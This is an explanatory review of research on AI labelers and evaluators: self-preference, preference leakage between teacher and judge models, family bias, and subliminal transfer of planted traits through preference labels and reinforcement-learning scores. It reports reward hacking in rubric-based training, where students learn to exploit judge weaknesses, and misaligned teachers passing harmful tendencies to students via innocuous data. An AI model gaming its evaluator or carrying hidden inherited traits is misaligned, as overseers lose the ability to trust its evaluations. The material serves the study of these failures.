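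Suppose every pair contains one response by the labeler and one by the student, both equally good, and the labeler chooses its own 60% of the time. The reward model does not know who wrote each response, but it can learn from features that distinguish the two authors. Say 80% of the labeler's responses end with a closing summary, compared with 10% of the student's. Exactly one response has a summary in 74% of pairs, and that response wins with probability

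$$\frac{0.8\times0.9\times0.6+0.2\times0.1\times0.4}{0.74}\approx0.595$$

A reward model that relied only on this feature would learn a score bonus of 0.38. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal student's odds of writing a closing summary would rise by a factor of about 46, raising the frequency from 10% to 84%. This could happen even if the labeler had no preference for summaries themselves, because they indicate which response is its own. If a related model then evaluates the student, preference leakage could make the change look like an improvement.

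Now suppose the student writes both responses. Neither has the labeler as author, so the label cannot reward authorship, only closeness to the labeler's habits. Take two versions of the same response, one with a closing summary and one without. The student writes the version with the summary 10% of the time, and the labeler would write it 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. If the labeler's score includes a bonus of 0.1 times the log-probability it gives each version, the summary is worth $0.1\times\ln 4\approx0.14$. The labeler then chooses it only 53% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal student's odds are its original odds multiplied by the labeler's:

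$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx0.44$$

The frequency rises from 10% to 31%. This route cannot teach the student a habit that the student never shows, but in DPO a pair containing the labeler's response can introduce one directly. The labeler may also pass on preferences with no obvious connection to style, since *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a labeler's hidden preference can reach a student through the labeler's scores.

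### When a model labels its own responses

If the student is also the labeler, the two start with the same tendencies, and training can reinforce them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme version in which a response's score is its log-probability under the current student.

Suppose a model is asked who South Africa's president is, and it answers Ramaphosa 60% of the time and Zuma 40%. With $\beta=1$, the formula for the ideal student squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Ramaphosa's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. With $\beta=0.1$, it reaches 99% after a single round. If Zuma had started at 60%, the wrong answer would have become entrenched just as quickly.

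In practice, self-labeling prompts the model to assess quality, so the scores can contain more than the model's confidence. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a model that scored its own responses, trained on the resulting pairs with DPO and repeated the process. Over the rounds, it got better at both following instructions and judging responses, though according to the paper the gains would probably level off in realistic settings. Lee and colleagues' direct-scoring result on helpful dialogue also suggests that a model can improve by training on its own scores.

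Gains can reverse after a few rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) compared an AI labeler with a method that derives scores from the student's own DPO training. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell in the third round with both. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts each round may have contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, that also trains the model's judging, because a labeler that stops improving gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit.

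A student model can get worse or develop a stronger habit for reasons other than a labeler favoring its own text. In *AIPO* (2024), students trained repeatedly on their own responses became increasingly long-winded, even though a separate reward model supplied the labels. *AIPO* attributes this partly to the similarity between paired responses, which made DPO less reliable.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured drift in the rewards more directly. They studied reinforcement learning that has a model answer a question several times and rewards its most frequent answer. If five of eight answers are Zuma, which is wrong, and three are Ramaphosa, which is correct, each Zuma answer receives a reward of 1 and each Ramaphosa answer receives 0, so every reward is wrong. Setting each answer's reward to its frequency reduces the average error from 1 to 0.625,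 but Zuma still receives a higher reward than Ramaphosa.

On arithmetic problems, where the correct rewards were known, reward errors accumulated during training, and a growing share of them were rewards for wrong answers. The student's accuracy stopped improving. An AI labeler's scores depended less on the student's confidence overall, but could still follow it closely when the answer was wrong. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors in a separate test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from correct ones.

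This drift was measured in training, and it fits the idea that a model reinforces what it already finds likely. It is not evidence that labelers favor their own text, because the student wrote all the responses and the main methods never asked a labeler to compare responses by different authors.

The same question arises in newer training methods that use rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a labeler's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. To detect such a change, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the student every 20 steps with both the training labeler and a stronger model from another family. If the two differed only by a fixed amount of strictness, the gap between their scores would stay constant, so a widening gap suggests that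 the student is learning to exploit its labeler's weaknesses. These could include self-preference, but also any other weakness that the stronger model does not share.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a case in which the rubric caused the problem. After training, models judging with the rubric preferred the student, but models judging without it preferred the version before training. This happened even with a stronger labeler. The student had improved mainly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A labeler with no preference for its own text would have rewarded the added content too.

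## When the evaluator is related to the source of the training data

A model that favors its own text when judging (self-preference) may also favor a student model trained on that text. If GPT-4o writes a student's training responses and later evaluates the student, the student's answers may resemble GPT-4o's own closely enough to receive inflated scores. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave this inflation its name, and its experiments, first released in 2025, are the main evidence for it.

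### How the leakage score works

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B both as teachers and as evaluators. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, producing three versions of each student. They started from pre-trained models because an instruction-tuned one may already have learned from another AI's text. All three evaluators compared the versions in pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

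For two teachers $i$ and $j$, let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives the student trained on $i$'s text. The leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W(i,i)-W(i,j)}{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-W(j,i)}{W(j,j)+W(j,i)}\right)$$

Each fraction compares two evaluators' verdicts on the same student. If each evaluator gives its own student 60% and the other's student 40%, both fractions equal 20/100 and the score is 20%. If both evaluators give the same student 60% because it is better, the score is zero.

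On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's text to the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. Gemini preferred the GPT-4o-trained student in 36.8%. The score is 18.4%, almost the same as the 18.3-point gap between the two win rates.

| Student | Teachers and evaluators | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 28.7% | 17.7% |
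| Mistral-7B | LLaMA and Gemini | 19.8% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and LLaMA | 1.4% | −1.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.6% | 37.1% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA and Gemini | 18.4% | 25.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and LLaMA | 2.3% | 1.0% | 8.5% |

Li and colleagues note that scores are generally higher on Arena-Hard and suggest that its harder questions may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that only Arena-Hard allows ties, and the published scores count only outright wins. This lowers the win rates, so the same gap between evaluators is a larger fraction of them. Counting each tie as half a win, as in the last column, lowers the Arena-Hard average from 17% to 13%, about the same as on AlpacaEval 2.

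GPT-4o and LLaMA show almost no leakage in the published scores. On AlpacaEval 2, they gave the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's text nearly the same win rate, 61.6% and 60.3%. The result for Qwen on Arena-Hard is less clear because it depends on how ties are counted, and LLaMA called 52% of the comparisons ties, while GPT-4o called only 30%.

A leakage score does not show which of the two evaluators is biased, but a third evaluator can help. When LLaMA compared the Mistral students trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's text, it preferred the GPT-4o student in 49.5% of cases, about 6 points less often than GPT-4o did and 13 points more often than Gemini did. The pattern was nearly the same for the Qwen students. Three human annotators also compared the students on 100 questions. Compared with their choices, Gemini favored its own student most and LLaMA favored its own least. Gemini's bias alone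 might therefore explain much of the leakage between Gemini and LLaMA.

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its average preference leakage scores were 10–15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, but −3.5% and 0.9% when paired with LLaMA. Leakage is common in these experiments but depends on the models involved.

### Close and distant relatives

The researchers next varied the relationship between teacher and evaluator. To save money, they did this only with Mistral students and with GPT and Gemini models, a combination that had already shown strong leakage.

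| Relationship of teacher to evaluator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the evaluator's text, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the evaluator's text, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

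In the second and third rows, a Mistral model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's text, for example, wrote the training responses for a fresh Mistral student. GPT-4o still favored this student, although none of the student's training responses were written by GPT-4o. The leakage was almost as strong as before and did not depend on reusing the same prompts. A developer who uses training text from a small open model may therefore train a model that is related to a much larger one without knowing it.

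In the last two rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were still the teachers, but other models evaluated the students. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as evaluators, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data. The older evaluators may also be less consistent. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-3.5's verdicts often changed with the order of the responses, which could hide a real preference for a related model.

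Smaller students tended to show more leakage, though the trend comes mostly from Arena-Hard. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the average score was 35.4% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 27.9% for Qwen-2.5-14B. On AlpacaEval 2, the five Qwen-2.5 students, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, all scored between 18.6% and 23.2%, with no steady decline as size increased. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the training text, such as its format.

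Diluting the teacher's text reduced leakage without a clear cutoff. The researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and replaced part of the teacher's text with either human-written responses or responses from many other models. In both cases, the score rose roughly in proportion to the teacher's share, which ranged from 10% to 100%.

Leakage also varied by topic, from 7.7% for math questions to 31.4% for programming. Li and colleagues suggest that subjective questions, among which they count programming, leave more room for taste. Programs often have a checkable result, but an evaluator that only reads the code cannot run it to check.

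### Training on labels instead of text

In most of these experiments, the students learned by imitating a teacher's text, not from preference labels. The 23.6% score therefore measures how that text affected the students, using an evaluator that gives higher scores to such text. One experiment used preference labels instead of the text.

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on data they describe as human-written. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini each label the better of two responses to each prompt in a sample from UltraFeedback, and trained a separate student on each model's labels with DPO. The average leakage score fell to 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2).

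The paper's wording leaves open whether the compared responses came from UltraFeedback's stored answers, which many different models wrote, or from the fine-tuned student. Either way, the two labelers did not write new responses for the student to imitate. But UltraFeedback includes some answers by earlier OpenAI models, so GPT-4o may have favored a few responses from related models.

This makes the 5.2% result much closer to an imprint in the strict sense than the 23.6% result. But the 5.2% result is weak evidence that an imprint occurred. Rewording the evaluation prompt moved one Arena-Hard score for the imitation students from 28.7% to 38.7% and another from −1.5% to 4.5%. When the researchers only showed an untuned student four of a teacher's responses as examples, the average score was −2.7%, which suggests that differences of a few points can appear without any leakage. The label experiment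 also used only one student model and one pair of labelers.

Li and colleagues suggest that DPO leaks less because learning from pairs involves less memorization than reproducing text. But the training data also differed between the two experiments. The imitation students saw whole responses by their future evaluator, while the DPO students saw only its choices between texts it hadn't written. DPO on pairs that contained GPT-4o's own responses might have produced a much higher score. The low score therefore applies to an evaluator that labeled the pairs but wrote none of the responses in them.

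### An inflated score and a changed student

Leakage requires a student that has learned something from its source and an evaluator that rewards what the student learned. Either can occur without the other. Both evaluators preferred the student trained on GPT-4o's text to the one trained on LLaMA's, so the two students clearly differed. But their leakage score on AlpacaEval 2 was close to zero because the evaluators agreed.

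A labeler could also give a student a lasting habit that the labeler does not reward as an evaluator. If GPT-4o's labels made a student mention exercise slightly more often, but mentioning exercise did not affect how GPT-4o or Gemini compared answers, the leakage score would be zero. Conversely, an evaluator can favor a related model that was never trained on its text or labels, because the two share pre-training data or design choices. That preference would look like leakage.

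An unrelated evaluator can therefore show whether a student keeps its advantage when judged by different preferences, while a direct count of a feature, such as mentions of exercise, would show whether the student's behavior changed.

### What the evaluator responds to

Li and colleagues tested whether evaluators recognize their students' text, which could lead them to favor it. They asked each evaluator whether a single response came from a model trained on its data, and which of two responses came from its student. Accuracy was mostly near the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 41.0% on single responses and 52.0% on pairs, Gemini scored 53.2% and 44.2%, and LLaMA scored 41.8% and 29.8%.

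The last figure is odd because a model that could not tell the students apart should be right about half the time. LLaMA may have detected a difference but picked the wrong student, perhaps by attributing the better answer to its own student. The question was also hard, because a model has no obvious way to predict what a student trained on its text would write. Poor accuracy on it does not rule out a more implicit kind of recognition.

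After training on 80% of the three students' responses, BERT, a small language model, identified which student wrote each of the rest with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The students had therefore picked up distinct features, but this test does not show that the evaluators relied on them. Removing style or format from the responses lowered the strongest leakage scores, which is more direct evidence that they did. Style and format thus seem to account for part of the effect, although rewriting a response can also change its quality.

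Predictability is another possible explanation for the family preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured it in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The evaluator gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in responses from its own family, against 25% in responses from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating 61% as the share caused by predictability, since a common factor could make a text both easier to predict and better. They also measured only the first 400 characters of each response.

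### Do evaluators favor relatives without special training?

Awuni and colleagues tested the family preference that exists before anyone adds shared training data, since they trained no students and no evaluator judged its own text. Evaluators from each family compared responses from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

A simple way to measure family preference would be to compare an evaluator's support for its own family with its support for the others. That mixes bias with quality. In this balanced design, the average support that evaluator family $j$ gives candidate family $c$ is

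$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that comes from this particular combination. Comparing the candidates of a single evaluator gives $\tfrac43(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, so a strong family looks biased. Comparing evaluators on the same candidate removes $b_f$ and leaves $\tfrac43\gamma_{ff}$.

The simple method gave the Qwen evaluators a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi evaluators −0.4. But Qwen evaluators gave Qwen's responses 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from other families' evaluators, and the figures for Yi were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore favored their relatives by 7.6 points. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across the four families was 6.7. Li and colleagues' leakage score has the same advantage because it also compares evaluators on the same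 student.

The estimate held up when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of quality, but this check covered only 248 comparisons because the two annotators agreed on two-thirds of the items. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Leaving out the Qwen evaluators almost halved the average, to 3.7 points. The average may also understate family preference, because the evaluators reversed their verdict in 55% of cases when the responses switched order, and each reversal counted as a tie.

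Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude evaluators gave related models higher scores, while Llama and Mistral evaluators did not. Llama also showed the weakest preference in the experiments by Li, Awuni and their colleagues, so the difference between families may be real. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures personality traits in AI responses, found a significant family effect for 17 of 40 traits with a Gemini annotator and 13 of 40 with a Claude annotator. Chance alone would produce about two of 40 at the usual significance threshold. An evaluator can apparently favor related models on some traits but not on others.

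More recent models show smaller or less regular effects. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient toward their own families, without changing the overall comparison between models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 evaluated agents that explain the internal workings of neural networks. GPT-5.4 scored its own agent's descriptions at 0.48, while Gemini scored them at 0.58. On task accuracy, however, each evaluator scored its own agent 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other evaluator did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen 72B gave related models a win rate 2.78 points lower than other evaluators did. By contrast, *The Judge Is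 Not Impartial* (2026) found that every evaluator it tested favored its own medical answers.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for family preference and leakage from training data. They trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to coach dental hygiene students, using responses written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five evaluators then scored the coaches, including larger Granite and Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 5.5. None met the researchers' criterion for favoring its own family or the source of the training data. The larger Qwen model rated the Granite coach's correctness higher than the Qwen coach's (0.857 to 0.821), while Gemma, which is unrelated to both, slightly preferred the Qwen coach.

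This is a useful counterexample, but not a close replication. Both coaches learned from Claude, so the researchers could not compare them with a student of a different teacher. Instead, they checked whether the gap between evaluators changed as the amount of Claude's text increased. Several evaluators gave most answers the top score, which left little room for a preference to appear. For correctness and completeness, all five evaluators also received Claude's response as the reference answer, so Claude's style could have influenced even the evaluators from other companies.

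Labels can also teach features that only their source rewards. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trained a ranking model on one AI judge's labels and evaluated it with an independent judge. The model scored 0.577 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, while a simpler model that learned from it scored 0.771. The paper suggests that the first model had learned quirks of its judge that the independent judge did not reward, and that the simpler model filtered them out. The two models also had different designs, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. If it is correct, the first model should score much higher with the judge that wrote its labels.

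### Leaderboards

Li and colleagues found that three popular benchmarks with GPT-4 as the evaluator (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench) include models trained on GPT text. To see whether this affects rankings, they compared AlpacaEval 2 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. The GPT-4 model that serves as AlpacaEval 2's evaluator ranked one place higher.

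These shifts are in the direction expected from leakage, but they are tiny. The average of 1.33 comes from three closely related models whose shifts total four places, among 41 models compared. The two leaderboards also use different prompts, which alone could easily shift a model by one or two places. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage has a larger effect than GPT-4's preference for its own responses, but a difference of a third of a place is too small to support this. A stronger test would compare the shifts of many models trained on GPT text with those of many models of similar ability trained without it.

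### When one model has several roles

Many studies of AI feedback use related models to produce the training data and to evaluate the result. The experiments by Sharma and colleagues are an important case because they used GPT-4 as teacher, labeler and evaluator. Leakage threatens their conclusions more for some comparisons between students than for others.

GPT-4's labels raised the scores of GPT-3.5's students by more than ten points, and leakage probably explains only a small part of that gain. The students with and without the labels had learned from the same teacher's text, and Li and colleagues' label experiment found a gap of less than three points on the newer version of the same benchmark.

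Evaluator bias is a greater threat to the finding that imitating GPT-4 worked as well as or better than imitating GPT-3.5 and then training on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 was the evaluator, and one student had learned from its text while the other had learned mainly from GPT-3.5's. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o rated students trained on its own text five or six points higher than LLaMA did. A bonus of that size could make a narrow advantage for feedback look like a tie, but it could not by itself produce a large advantage for imitation.

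Sharma and colleagues also compared imitating GPT-4 with using GPT-4 for both the responses and the labels. Both students were trained on the evaluator's text, one through imitation and the other largely through preference pairs, so some of the bonus should cancel out. The 5.2% score for DPO does not apply to this comparison, because the pairs behind that score contained no new responses by the labeler. Having Claude evaluate the GPT-4 students, and GPT-4 the Claude students, would have been an easy check on all these results.

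Other comparisons are less exposed to this problem. Li and colleagues list the Google study by Lee and colleagues among works that use the same or related models for data and evaluation, but the study's main results come from human evaluators. Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evaluate student models trained on GPT-4o's labels.

Choosing an evaluator from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had nine evaluators score the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, and measured how similarly each evaluator and model behaved. All nine gave higher scores to models more like themselves. Two models with different names may have learned from much of the same text, and the inheritance experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that sharing text can matter more than belonging to the same model family.

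## Traits planted in a labeler and sought in the student

A labeler's preference for long answers can pass to a student because the compared responses differ in length. It is less obvious how a preference for owls could pass through labels on lists of numbers. To find out, researchers deliberately give a labeler a preference, have it judge text unrelated to that preference, and then test the student for it. Because they planted the preference, they know what to look for, whereas ordinary labelers have many preferences that nobody knows to test for.

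### Subliminal learning

The idea comes from experiments on imitation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose, although its training data never mentioned them. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the published study, reports that students of GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher also led students to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues call it subliminal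 learning when a student acquires a teacher's trait from text with no meaningful connection to that trait.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having a common origin. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. That proof covers a student trained to imitate the teacher's output. In preference training, the student may never see anything the labeler wrote, and each binary label carries at most one bit of information.

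### Labels on lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels alone can pass a trait from a labeler to a student. They used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the student and another as the labeler. The student had no instructions about animals. It received prompts such as a request to extend "796, 689, 494" with up to ten more numbers, and it wrote five continuations for each prompt.

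The labeler then processed every continuation twice, once with instructions saying that it loved cats (or lions, or pandas) and once with neutral instructions. It gave no verdict. The researchers instead measured how probable the list was under each set of instructions and took the difference:

$$\text{score}=\log P(\text{list}\mid\text{cat instructions})-\log P(\text{list}\mid\text{neutral instructions})$$

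The list with the highest score became the preferred response, and the list with the lowest score became the rejected one. A list with a log-probability of −30.2 under the cat instructions and −30.5 under the neutral ones scores 0.3. It ranks above a list that scores 0.1, even if that second list is far more probable under both sets of instructions.

Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with every label reversed. A control student learned from pairs chosen by neutral probability alone. They also trained students to imitate either the preferred or the rejected lists. They then asked each student, in 50 wordings, to choose its favorite of five animals, and recorded the probability of each answer. In the table, the first two columns of figures compare each student with the control. The "gap" columns compare the students trained on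 normal and reversed labels, or on preferred and rejected lists.

| Planted animal | DPO, normal labels | DPO, reversed labels | DPO gap | DPO gap, second round | Imitation gap | Imitation gap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.92 |

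The paper gives no unit for these figures. They are probably percentage points of probability, because a gap of 13.34 in natural logarithms would mean that one student was over 600,000 times as likely as the other to choose cats.

The reversed labels make this a strong design because both DPO students saw the same lists, written by the neutral student, so any consistent difference between them must come from the labels. That difference is an imprint in the strict sense for cats and lions, but it is close to zero for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the labeler's initial preference for pandas was weaker, though they had chosen all three animals because the labeler already showed some preference for them.

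They also describe the effect for cats and lions as larger than in the earlier imitation experiments, but they compare a gap between two students pushed in opposite directions with a gap between one student and a control. Students trained on an animal-loving teacher's own numbers gained 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas over a control. When both methods are measured against a control, labels had a slightly smaller effect than the teacher's numbers for cats, a much larger one for lions and a much smaller one for pandas.

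The paper's uncertainty ranges reflect only the 50 wordings of one question. They do not show how much retraining the students would change the result, which could matter a great deal for preferences this small.

In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists and the labeler scored those. According to the abstract, the trait strengthens over repeated rounds. It did for all three animals under imitation, but under DPO the gap shrank for all three. The simple formula for repeated training predicts steady growth if the labeler rewards the feature itself. Here the labeler rewarded certain number lists, and the liking for cats was a side effect, which need not grow at the same rate or at all.

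### Labelers that answer in words

Magistrali and colleagues also tried a labeler that chose between two responses, as ordinary labelers do. The student wrote two lists, and the researchers prompted the labeler to choose the one that better matched its "inner preferences". They averaged the labeler's answers over both orders of the lists.

The table shows the percentage of the 50 wordings for which the student trained on normal labels gave the planted animal a higher probability than the student trained on reversed labels did. If the labels passed the trait on to the student, the figures would be well above 50%.

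| Labeler | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability scoring, for comparison | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| In words, trait from instructions | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| In words, trait from fine-tuning and instructions | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| In words, trait from fine-tuning only | 0% | 58% | 70% |

When the labeler had only instructions, the student trained on reversed labels showed more liking for cats than the student trained on normal labels in all 50 wordings. The paper describes this 0% result as a failure to separate the students, but it is a complete separation in the wrong direction. Both students also showed more liking for cats than the control did, the normal-label student in 82% of wordings and the reversed-label student in 100%. Some of the increase therefore did not depend on the direction of the labels, and it would have looked like success in an experiment with only normal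 labels and a control.

The fine-tuned labeler did better for lions and pandas, so verdicts given in words may be able to transmit a planted trait under some conditions. But the results are too erratic to establish this, because the effect was consistently reversed for one of the three animals.

### A labeler's scores in reinforcement learning

Subtracting the neutral score removed most of the labeler's ordinary preferences, leaving little besides the planted trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi used the full score and also had the student write new text throughout training.

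The student was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the student wrote a group of eight attempts, and each attempt received a score. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of either invented words or decimal numbers. Each labeler was a copy of the student's own model with a liking for one animal, planted through either instructions or fine-tuning on 400 preference items. The lists could not include the animals' names. The labeler scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list.

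A student trained this way changes for many reasons, such as learning the required format. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs that began with the same weights and prompts. For example, one student's labeler preferred elephants and the other's preferred tigers. They measured how much more probable "elephant" was than "tiger" for each student in 40 sentences about its favorite animal, and compared how this changed in the two students.

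The study used two students, two ways of planting the trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for a total of 48 combinations. The researchers excluded two because the untrained student broke the list rules too often. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved in the labeler's direction at a 5% false-discovery rate, a threshold meant to keep false alarms to about one in 20 findings. An 18th narrowly missed that threshold but met the study's looser one of 10%. Six of the 18 used lists containing only numbers, so no letters of an animal's name could have leaked into the text.

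The other 28 combinations gave no clear result. Traits may still have passed to the student in some of them, but 17 already had at least 16 pairs of runs, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation. No combination met the threshold in the opposite direction.

The effects are tiny. On average across the 18 combinations, the odds of choosing one animal over the other were about 1.07 times as high in one student as in its partner. If those two animals were the only possible answers and one student was evenly split, its partner would choose the favored animal 51.7% of the time. The ratio ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18 across combinations, although the researchers warn against comparing sizes across students or animal pairs. Results varied so much with the random seed that a single pair of runs was almost uninformative.

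The two labelers rewarded mostly the same things, and what they shared made up 96–99.6% of their effect. In most combinations, both students' preferences moved in the same direction by different amounts. A developer who compared a student before and after training would mainly see this shared movement, so finding the trait required comparing the student with a second one trained with a different labeler.

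### The four stages

Kim and Choi explain when a trait passes by breaking the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behavior. Their account begins with one training step. For every list $c$ that the student writes, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two labelers' scores, after scaling the scores within each group. Let $k(c)$ be the amount by which learning to write that list would shift the student from "tiger" towards "elephant". The expected gap between the two students after one step is approximately

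$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because each group's scores average zero, the sum acts as a covariance: it is large when the lists that the elephant labeler favors are also the ones that move the student towards elephants.

Suppose the elephant labeler favors the invented word "phanel" ($d=+0.1$) and the tiger labeler favors "gitero" ($d=-0.1$). If learning "phanel" shifts the student towards elephants ($k=+2$) and learning "gitero" shifts it towards tigers ($k=-2$), both products are +0.2 and the total is +0.4. If both words shift the student equally towards elephants, the products cancel. If the two shifts are swapped, the student moves against its labeler's preference. Each labeler's scores stay the same across all three cases.

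Emission means that the planted trait affects the scores at all. The researchers tested for this by comparing labelers, and in 45 of 46 combinations, those with different animals disagreed more than those with the same animal but different instructions or fine-tuning seeds. With invented words, each labeler tended to favor the letters in its animal's name. With numbers, labelers slightly preferred larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but the preference was unrelated to the animal's real size.

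These patterns reflect word associations more than affection. Replacing "You love" with "You hate" in the instructions barely changed the labeler's preferences among number lists. In six combinations retrained with new wording, telling the labeler that it loved the animal produced an effect in five, that it hated the animal in three, and that it had merely read about the animal in two. Labelers fine-tuned on comparisons that named both animals in the same words learned the intended preference but did not pass it on. What the student picks up seems to depend on how the experimenters planted the trait, and a labeler that got the same preference from another source might not affect the student.

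Absorption, the match between $d$ and $k$, predicted transfer moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.49 over 35 combinations. But the combination with the highest absorption showed no clear effect, and two with near-zero or negative absorption did.

During the transfer stage, small pushes must add up over 80 training steps. The student's writing changes during those steps, and so does the effect of learning a given list. In some runs, the match between scores and student reversed before training ended. Even its value late in training predicted the direction of the final result in only 51 of 102 pairs of runs, no better than chance. The four stages help explain which combinations are prone to transfer, but they can't be used to predict the result of a particular run.

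A preference can rise in a fixed sentence such as "My favorite animal is the…" without changing the student's free answers, because the rise may not affect the form of the name that the student uses there. The researchers sampled answers for 12 combinations, and two showed a change, of less than one percentage point on their measure. Neither change was significant after they corrected for testing 12 combinations. The shift in probabilities is well supported, but there is only weak evidence that anyone would notice it in the animals these students choose.

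### Removing the difference between the labelers

To check the cause, Kim and Choi scored each list with both labelers and split the score into a shared part $c$ (the average) and a trait part $s$ (half the difference). They then trained on

$$r=c+\alpha s$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the original score, while $\alpha=0$ removes the trait part and keeps the shared part. The test covered two combinations, with eight pairs of runs each. The measured shift fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, though the students moved almost as far from their starting point as before.

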